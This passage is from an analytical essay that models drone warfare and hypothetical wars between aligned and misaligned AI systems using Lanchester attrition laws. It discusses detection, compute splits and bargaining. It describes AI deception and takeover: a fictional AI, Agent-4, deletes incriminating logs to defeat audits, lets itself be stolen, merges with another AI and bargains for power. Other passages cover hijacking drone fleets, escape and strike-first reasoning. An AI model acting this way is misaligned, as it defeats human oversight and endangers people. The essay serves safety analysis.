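Small attacks are still useful if the defender can run out of interceptors. If Y's launchers have only 30 interceptors in total, the first wave of 30 drones uses them all, and the next 20 drones destroy every launcher. Real interceptors also miss. If each stops its target 90% of the time, about three of the first 30 drones get through, so the threshold is less sharp than in the equation.

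### Drone losses in Ukraine and the Gulf

Ukraine produces and launches about four million drones a year, according to NDTV's column, which puts Russian deaths at an estimated 10,000 a month and attributes Russian casualties overwhelmingly to drones. Even if drones caused all of those deaths, Ukraine would be launching about 33 drones for each soldier killed. Many drones scout, carry supplies, attack vehicles or wound soldiers, so this ratio is not a failure rate, but it is a reason not to treat each drone as a unit that kills one soldier.

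Jamming accounts for some of the waste. In the 2024 talk *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence*, Scharre said that most drones in Ukraine were remotely piloted and completely dependent on the link to their operators. A jammer that blocks one radio link can stop every drone that relies on it, a physical form of correlated failure. Crews have since adapted, and Xen and Creedican describe drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot affect, and others that can switch between direct radio, relays, satellites and mobile-phone networks.

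Russian and Ukrainian air defences are both porous, according to NDTV's column. Neither army has gained a lasting advantage from its drones. In 2024, CNAS attributed this to each side quickly copying the other's inventions, since much of the technology is commercial. RAND found that artillery, rather than drones, was the main source of massed fire for much of the war in Ukraine, and that cheap drones could complement it in long conflicts.

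The war with Iran put interception under more strain. Scharre (2026), in *خسارة حرب المستقبل*, an essay in Arabic translation, reports that Iran fired more than 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones in 39 days, or about 170 a day. NDTV's column estimates that shooting down a Shahed drone with a Patriot missile costs $4 million, which is 114 to 571 times the price of the drone. The United States used about half of its Patriot missiles and will need years to replace them. In Hughes's terms, Iran could wear down the defence even with attacks that caused little damage.

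Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) reports that over the same period the United States hit more than 13,000 targets and used AI to help plan its operations. Iran kept firing despite the strikes. If its launchers were mostly hidden while American bases and radars were visible, the ambush law would describe the fighting better than the square law. Iranian attacks destroyed or damaged at least eight American aircraft, including a $300 million E-3 early-warning aircraft, one of only 16.

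*The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (Arquilla, 2026) concludes that AI-aided air power failed against Iran. It failed to achieve America's political aims, but attrition is measured by losses, and American losses were very low. Even if every damaged aircraft counts as lost, the US lost eight aircraft and seven service members in a campaign of 13,000 strikes.

### Why more compute does not mean more weapons

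Each autonomous weapon needs a controller, which can be a human, an AI copy in a data centre or a model on the weapon's own chip. Suppose a side owns 10,000 drones but has enough compute to control only 2,000. Doubling its compute lets it fly 4,000, but once it can control all 10,000, more compute doesn't let it fly any more. If its launch sites can send up only 1,000 at a time, the compute to control 2,000 is already more than it can use.

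Factories are the most obvious limit. The United States has far more AI compute than Ukraine, but according to NDTV's column the US Army buys only 50,000 drones a year, while Ukraine makes 80 times as many. A planned increase to 340,000 in 2027 would still be less than a tenth of Ukraine's output. The comparison is imperfect, because America spends much of its budget on larger weapons, but having more compute clearly hasn't been enough to give the US more drones. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) lists eight bottlenecks that the US military has to overcome before it can use AI as widely as it wants, and uses autonomous drones as its main example.

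Weapons may also be based too far from the fighting to be fully used. *No Dominant Strategy for Air Dominance* (Sharp, 2025) models 500 uncrewed aircraft that the US Air Force might fly from 25 sites in Japan and the Philippines to defend Taiwan. It assumes a combat radius of 750 nautical miles and runways of at least 6,000 feet. The number of flights per day depends on how far the bases are from Taiwan and on whether the aircraft return at once or stay to watch the area. More flights require more fuel, weapons and maintenance.

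Sharp finds no single best way to use the aircraft, and he leaves out combat with Chinese forces, so his model cannot predict who would win. But it shows why the total number of aircraft overstates the force available in a battle. If each aircraft spent two hours over the target in every 12-hour cycle of flying, refuelling and repair, only about 83 of the 500 would be there at any moment. A closer base could double that number without adding aircraft or chips.

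An AI copy in a data centre cannot steer a drone whose link the enemy has jammed. Putting a small model on each drone avoids this problem, but then the useful compute is what was built into the drones at the factory, and a large data centre elsewhere cannot add to it during the fight. Hamilton and Ochmanek (2020), in *Operating Low-Cost, Reusable Unmanned Aerial Vehicles in Contested Environments*, propose a mesh of drones that works as a closed system so that outside disruption should not affect it, but such a mesh could not receive outside help either.

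A misaligned AI without factories could try to take over weapons that others have built. A fleet that accepts orders from one central system would be the most valuable target, because a single intrusion could switch thousands of drones to the AI's side. Drones that check orders on board, or accept them from several independent systems, would be harder to take over. The AI would also need people or machines to charge, arm and launch any drones it captured.

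## What a compute advantage is worth under each law

The table shows the outcome of a fight to the finish under three divisions of the world's compute. It assumes that both sides run the same kind of copies, so that their numbers are proportional to their compute, and that the copies are equally effective. It also shows how much more effective the smaller side's copies would need to be for an even match.

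| Compute split | Edge the smaller side needs, linear law | Edge the smaller side needs, square law | Larger side keeps, linear law | Larger side keeps, square law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 33% | 75% |
| 75/25 | 3 | 9 | 67% | 94% |
| 90/10 | 9 | 81 | 89% | 99% |

At 60/40, the laws differ mainly in how many copies the winner loses. If the two sides have 100 equally effective copies in total, the larger side wins with 20 left under the linear law and 45 under the square law. At 90/10, the larger side loses few copies under either law, but the laws differ in how secure its victory is. If the smaller side's copies were 20 times as effective, the smaller side would win under the linear law, while under the square law the larger side would still win with 78 of its 90 copies left. With Osipov's exponent of 3/2, the smaller side's copies would need to be 1.8 times as effective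 to match the larger side at 60/40, 5.2 times at 75/25 and 27 times at 90/10.

The table counts every copy as a fighter, but an aligned side would also have hospitals, power grids and businesses to run. With 75% of the compute, it loses its numerical advantage if it can spare only a third of its copies for the fight. That fraction is two-thirds with 60% of the compute and one-ninth with 90%. These fractions are the same under every law because they mark the point where both sides have equal numbers in the fight.

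### What unity is worth

A majority of the compute is also worth less if its owners fight separately. Under the square law, a united side with 30% of the compute beats a side with 70% that is split into six or more equal groups and fights one group at a time. With 100 copies in total, the smaller side's strength is 30², or 900, while six groups of about 11.7 copies have a combined strength of only 817, so the smaller side wins with about nine copies left. With five groups, the combined strength is 980 and the larger side wins, but only about nine copies of its last group survive.

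In general, the majority loses once the number of groups exceeds the square of the force ratio. A 60% majority can therefore afford two groups but not three, while a 90% majority could fight in 80. Division matters less if the exponent is lower. With a force ratio r and an exponent α above 1, the number of groups has to exceed

r^(α/(α − 1))

When 70 copies fight 30, the majority loses if it is split into 13 groups and the exponent is 3/2, or into 40 groups and the exponent is 1.3. Under the linear law, the majority wins with 40 copies left however many groups it fights in.

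The groups fight one at a time only if the others cannot help in time. If each copy removes an enemy copy every 20 days, the first of the six groups lasts about eight days. At one removal an hour, it lasts about 25 minutes. Legal rules could easily delay help for that long. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* points out that a defensive AI would need the owner's permission to stop a hostile system on someone else's computers. Without that permission, perhaps only a police AI could act, and its powers would depend on the country.

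In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a fictional scenario by the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, each side combines its forces. Agent-4, a misaligned American AI, lets Chinese hackers steal it and then merges with Deep-1, a misaligned Chinese AI later called Deep-2. The US government in turn forces Agent-4's developer to sell most of its compute to the company that runs Elara-3, an aligned AI. Each merger is an advantage in itself under the square law, but under the linear law it helps only through what the partners can learn from each other.

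In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein suggests building AI systems with many different designs so that they would struggle to coordinate against people. He borrows an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a man with six bullets holds off a mob of twenty because the mob cannot act together. But different designs might make it harder for aligned systems to work together too, so people would need another way to coordinate them, such as a common command.

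### Few large copies or many small ones

A side with total compute C that gives each copy an amount c can run C/c copies. Suppose that a copy's effectiveness grows as c^g. The side's strength is then proportional to

c^g · (C/c)^α = C^α · c^(g − α)

Larger copies therefore help only if g is greater than α, which is 1 under the linear law and 2 under the square law. Doubling a copy's compute has to more than double its effectiveness under the linear law and more than quadruple it under the square law. In the earlier example, a copy with ten times the compute is 16 times as effective, so g is about 1.2 and the larger copy helps only under the linear law.

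g probably varies with the task. Goldstein cites research in which models' accuracy improved predictably with each tenfold increase in data or compute, and other research in which larger models could suddenly do tasks that smaller ones could not do at all. Both findings concern training, but models that take more compute to train usually take more to run. Near such a jump, a slightly larger copy is far more effective, so g is very high. Past the jump, g may fall below 1, and the best choice would then be to run as many copies as possible of the smallest model that can do the job.

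Under the ambush law, the threshold is 1 for the hidden side and 2 for the visible side. If g is 1.5, hidden attackers should run a few powerful copies and visible defenders should run many small ones.

Forecasts of how many copies will exist vary enormously. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky estimates that the computers used to train the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, Elara-3's developer has a little over 300,000 automated researchers after the merger. The first figure is roughly a thousand times the second, though they rest on different assumptions about dates and hardware and don't estimate the same thing. A side outnumbered a thousand to one would need copies a thousand times as effective as the enemy's to match it under the linear law, and a million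 times as effective under the square law.

### What detection is worth

A misaligned system that nobody has identified can choose its targets, while the defenders have to search for it. Suppose 100 machines each run one copy, 70 aligned and 30 misaligned, and the two kinds look the same from outside. Each misaligned copy disables an aligned copy every 20 days. Each aligned copy inspects machines at random, including ones that no longer run anything, and spends 20 days on each. Inspecting a machine that runs a misaligned copy always exposes the copy and stops it.

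This is the ambush law. The hidden side's strength is 2 × 30 = 60 and the visible side's is 70²/100 = 49, so the misaligned copies win with five or six left. If the aligned side had known which copies were hostile, the square law would have applied and the aligned side would have won with 63 left.

The aligned side needs only a small improvement to win instead, either inspecting 23% faster or adding 12 copies on 12 new machines. Beyond that point, compute is a poor substitute for detection, because new machines are also new places to hide. If the aligned side doubles its copies to 140, its strength rises to 115, rather than quadrupling to 196. If it halves the time an inspection takes, its strength rises to 98, which would otherwise require 74% more compute.

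Extra compute cannot bring the aligned side's losses below 30 copies. When almost all the machines run aligned copies, there is about one inspector per machine. A misaligned copy then survives for 20 days on average, long enough to disable one aligned copy. To lose fewer than 30, the aligned side has to inspect faster or know where to look. If it could identify all the misaligned copies in advance, it would lose only seven.

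Testing copies before the fighting could help even more. Suppose developers test all 100 copies and shut down every one that fails. If the test catches 80% of the misaligned copies and wrongly fails 10% of the aligned ones, 63 aligned copies face 6 misaligned ones. To reach the same ratio without a test, the aligned side would need 315 copies, or 4.5 times its original compute.

Such a test might come too late or give no clear answer. In AI Futures Project's scenario, Elara-3 and Agent-4 spend a week examining each other's records under government supervision. Agent-4 has already removed the most damaging evidence from its logs, so the results are ambiguous. The President orders Agent-4 shut down anyway, but by then China has a copy. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* adds that defenders may have no legal right to stop even a known threat until it breaks the law.

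In the scenario, the US offers 15% of its AI compute to countries that let American auditors search their large data centres for Agent-4. Under the ambush law, a visible side that gives up 15% of its copies loses 28% of its strength, so the exchange is worthwhile if the searches make detection at least 38% faster. The actual loss is smaller in this case because the countries use the compute to run Elara-3. However, according to the scenario, it is very uncertain whether auditors could reliably recognise an AI that was trying to disguise itself.

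### Would an aligned majority prevail?

Paul Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, named the main argument that aligned AI systems would gain influence in proportion to their share of compute. The argument is that aligned systems have no built-in disadvantage, because they can copy whatever strategy a misaligned system uses to gain power. Suppose ten groups each own 10% of the world's compute, and seven of them are aligned. If each aligned group can do what a misaligned group does, the aligned side should on average end up with about 70% of the influence.

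That result corresponds to an exponent of 1, but the argument for it depends on the two sides being equally able to use the same strategies, not on the exponent. A higher exponent would give a united majority more than its share. A lower one would favour small groups, but the majority could split into small groups too.

*Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (Carlsmith, 2025) lists reasons why good agents might be at a disadvantage against rivals. The most extreme case is a "locust-like" system that wants only to consume resources as fast as possible. It might burn most of a galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner, which a system with a use for the galaxy would not do. Two ordinary rivals would both gain by agreeing not to waste resources like this, but a locust would gain nothing from the agreement. Carlsmith also mentions more familiar handicaps. Good agents may refuse to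 lie or steal, they have fragile humans to protect, and they may spend more effort ensuring their successors share their values.

An aligned system may also inherit its users' mistakes. If it takes only actions that people understand well enough to approve, it cannot copy a strategy that is too subtle for them.

How much these handicaps matter depends on the exponent. Suppose a misaligned copy needs one hour for each attack, while an aligned copy needs five, four of them for human approval. Each aligned copy is then a fifth as effective. If the aligned side has 70% of the compute and fields 70 copies against 30, it loses under the linear law but wins under the square law with 20 copies left.

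Protecting people is a different kind of handicap, because it takes copies out of the fight. If half of the 70 aligned copies have to guard power stations and hospitals, only 35 are left to fight the other side's 30. The aligned side's advantage falls to about 1.2 under the linear law and 1.4 under the square law. Because the two sides are now close in number, a high exponent does little to offset the handicap.

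Aligned systems have advantages too. AI Futures Project argues that an aligned AI can prove its case more easily because it has no false story to maintain, and that people who recognise it as aligned will support it. In the scenario, that support gives Elara-3 far more compute than its rivals, which decides the race. The misaligned systems, however, can act without permission and attack wherever defence is hardest.

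The last point may matter more than numbers. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* argues that attackers need to win in only one domain, such as biological weapons, if that is enough for a takeover. It rates biology as strongly favourable to attackers and cyber conflict as moderately so, though it calls these ratings speculative. If there were six such domains and the defenders had an independent 90% chance of holding each, they would have a 53% chance of holding all six. More copies would help the defenders only if they improved the defence in the weakest domain. In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Byrnes (2022) also doubts that good AI systems could stop bad ones, partly because people might not trust the good ones enough to let them act.

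Karnofsky is pessimistic for a different reason. He expects a balance of power among AI systems to help little if the systems share goals opposed to those of humans and are willing to coordinate. He therefore focuses on the total number and resources of AIs compared with humans. By his estimate, the first several hundred million copies would equal 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. To match the whole workforce, they would have to be 10 to 20 times as effective as people under the linear law, and 100 to 400 times under the square law. But Karnofsky expects the copies to earn money and rent more computers until they number in the billions. Once the two populations are equal in size, both laws give the same result. Karnofsky assumes that there is no aligned majority of AIs, so his argument does not refute the case for one.

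Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, whose draft introduced the idea of a critical mass, are more hopeful about a balance of power. They suppose that each new AI has a 10% chance of being aligned. If a single AI takes control, humanity has a 10% chance of a good outcome, whereas if many AIs survive, about a tenth will be on humanity's side. They consider the second case safer.

A tenth of the compute could not defeat a united 90% without an edge of 9 under the linear law or 81 under the square law. The argument therefore depends on the misaligned systems being divided. Suppose there are 100 copies, with 45 in each of two misaligned blocs and 10 aligned. Whichever bloc the aligned systems join will outnumber the other 55 to 45 and win, with 10 copies left under the linear law and about 32 under the square law. Both blocs therefore have a reason to seek an alliance with the aligned systems, but the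 winning bloc might attack them afterwards.

In the draft's own model of conflict, which has no exponent, the first AI to become powerful eliminates the second if it can prepare an attack in less time than the second AI's lag plus the time the second needs to prepare a defence. If the lag is ten times the attack time and the defence takes half the attack time, the first AI almost certainly ends up alone. If the attack takes twice as long as the lag and ten times as long as the defence, the chance that the first AI ends up alone is about 0.3%. Compute matters in this model only if it shortens the preparations.

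Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also cite work suggesting that large investments may favour cyber defence. Suppose a system has 100 flaws and an attacker finds ten of them at random. If the defenders have fixed 90, the attacker has a 67% chance of knowing at least one unfixed flaw. If they have fixed 99, the chance is 10%. The last few fixes reduce the risk most, so a defender with plenty of compute could gain more from using it to fix flaws than either law implies.

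All of these arguments except the balance-of-power argument tend to assume two camps, which may never form. AI systems with different goals could fight each other for the same reasons people do, with humans on every side. If an AI escapes from an American company and helps a hostile government, Americans may call it misaligned while that government considers it loyal. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, more than a dozen countries refuse American inspections and begin using Agent-4. The aligned share of compute would then be a poor estimate of any army's size. Alignment would still matter, because an AI that its developer had successfully aligned would probably not have escaped.

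### Bargaining instead of fighting

The two sides might also prefer a settlement. Goldstein uses a standard model in which war destroys a fraction d of whatever the sides are fighting over, and the winner takes the rest. A side with probability p of winning expects p(1 − d) from a war, and its enemy expects (1 − p)(1 − d). These add up to less than the whole, so some peaceful division is always better for both. With even odds and 20% destruction, each side expects 40% from fighting, so both gain from any division between 40/60 and 60/40.

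Lanchester's exponent affects the settlement each side should accept. If the odds of victory equal the ratio of the two sides' strengths, misaligned systems with 30% of the compute have a 30% chance of winning under the linear law and about 16% under the square law. If war would destroy 20% of what is at stake, the misaligned systems should demand at least 24% of the total under the linear law and 12% under the square law. The aligned side should concede at most 44% and 32%, respectively.

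Disagreement about the exponent could cause a war. Suppose the misaligned side believes in the linear law and the aligned side believes in the square law. Their estimates of their own chances of winning then add up to 114%. If war would destroy less than about 13% of what is at stake, no peaceful division would satisfy both sides. Goldstein expects disagreements about the odds to be common, because test scores do not translate into chances of victory and nobody has experience of such a war. Each side would also have a reason to bluff. Some people might not consider a deal at all, because they regard AI systems as tools that cannot bargain.

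A settlement can also fail because one side is growing stronger. Goldstein mainly considers rapid improvement in AI, which would give humans a reason to attack before it was too late. New data centres could shift power the other way. If they reduced the misaligned AIs' share of compute from 30% to 10%, those AIs' chance of winning would fall to 10% under the linear law and to about 1% under the square law. Under the square law, the misaligned AIs would soon have almost nothing to bargain with, so they would have to settle or strike early.

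Compute is also awkward to offer in a settlement, because handing it over makes the next demand harder to refuse. If the aligned side gives up a tenth of the world's compute for peace, the split changes from 70/30 to 60/40, and its advantage falls from 5.4 to 2.25 under the square law and from 2.3 to 1.5 under the linear law. Goldstein sees the same difficulty in bargaining over an off switch, since accepting one weakens the AI.

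Even if war broke out, both sides might want to limit it. Human enemies often spare each other's cities because each has cities to lose, but AI systems may have no civilians or territory, and their data centres may be inside human cities. Goldstein mentions a possible remedy, based on a 1955 proposal by the physicist Leo Szilard, of publishing a list that matches each human city to a computing cluster. The threat of losing a cluster in retaliation would work only if the loss seriously set the AI back, which depends on how quickly it could replace the cluster.

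In AI Futures Project's scenario, Agent-4 and Deep-2 put their chance of a takeover at only 10%, yet they reach a deal that gives them 75% of outer space and leaves Elara-3 with Earth and the other 25%. If Elara-3 has a 90% chance of winning and cares only about its expected share of space, the deal makes sense for it only if war would destroy more than 72% of the value of that space. In the scenario, Elara-3 is so generous because it cares about the people who would die and is reluctant to risk losing everything. An enemy without those concerns can therefore get far more than its compute would justify under either law.

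Elara-3 could soon become strong enough to break the agreement, so the parties shut down about 90% of the world's AI compute until they can build another AI to enforce the agreement. The scenario's lead author says he had the deal hold rather than collapse largely because that was easier to model. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo found the events a little too fast and too optimistic.
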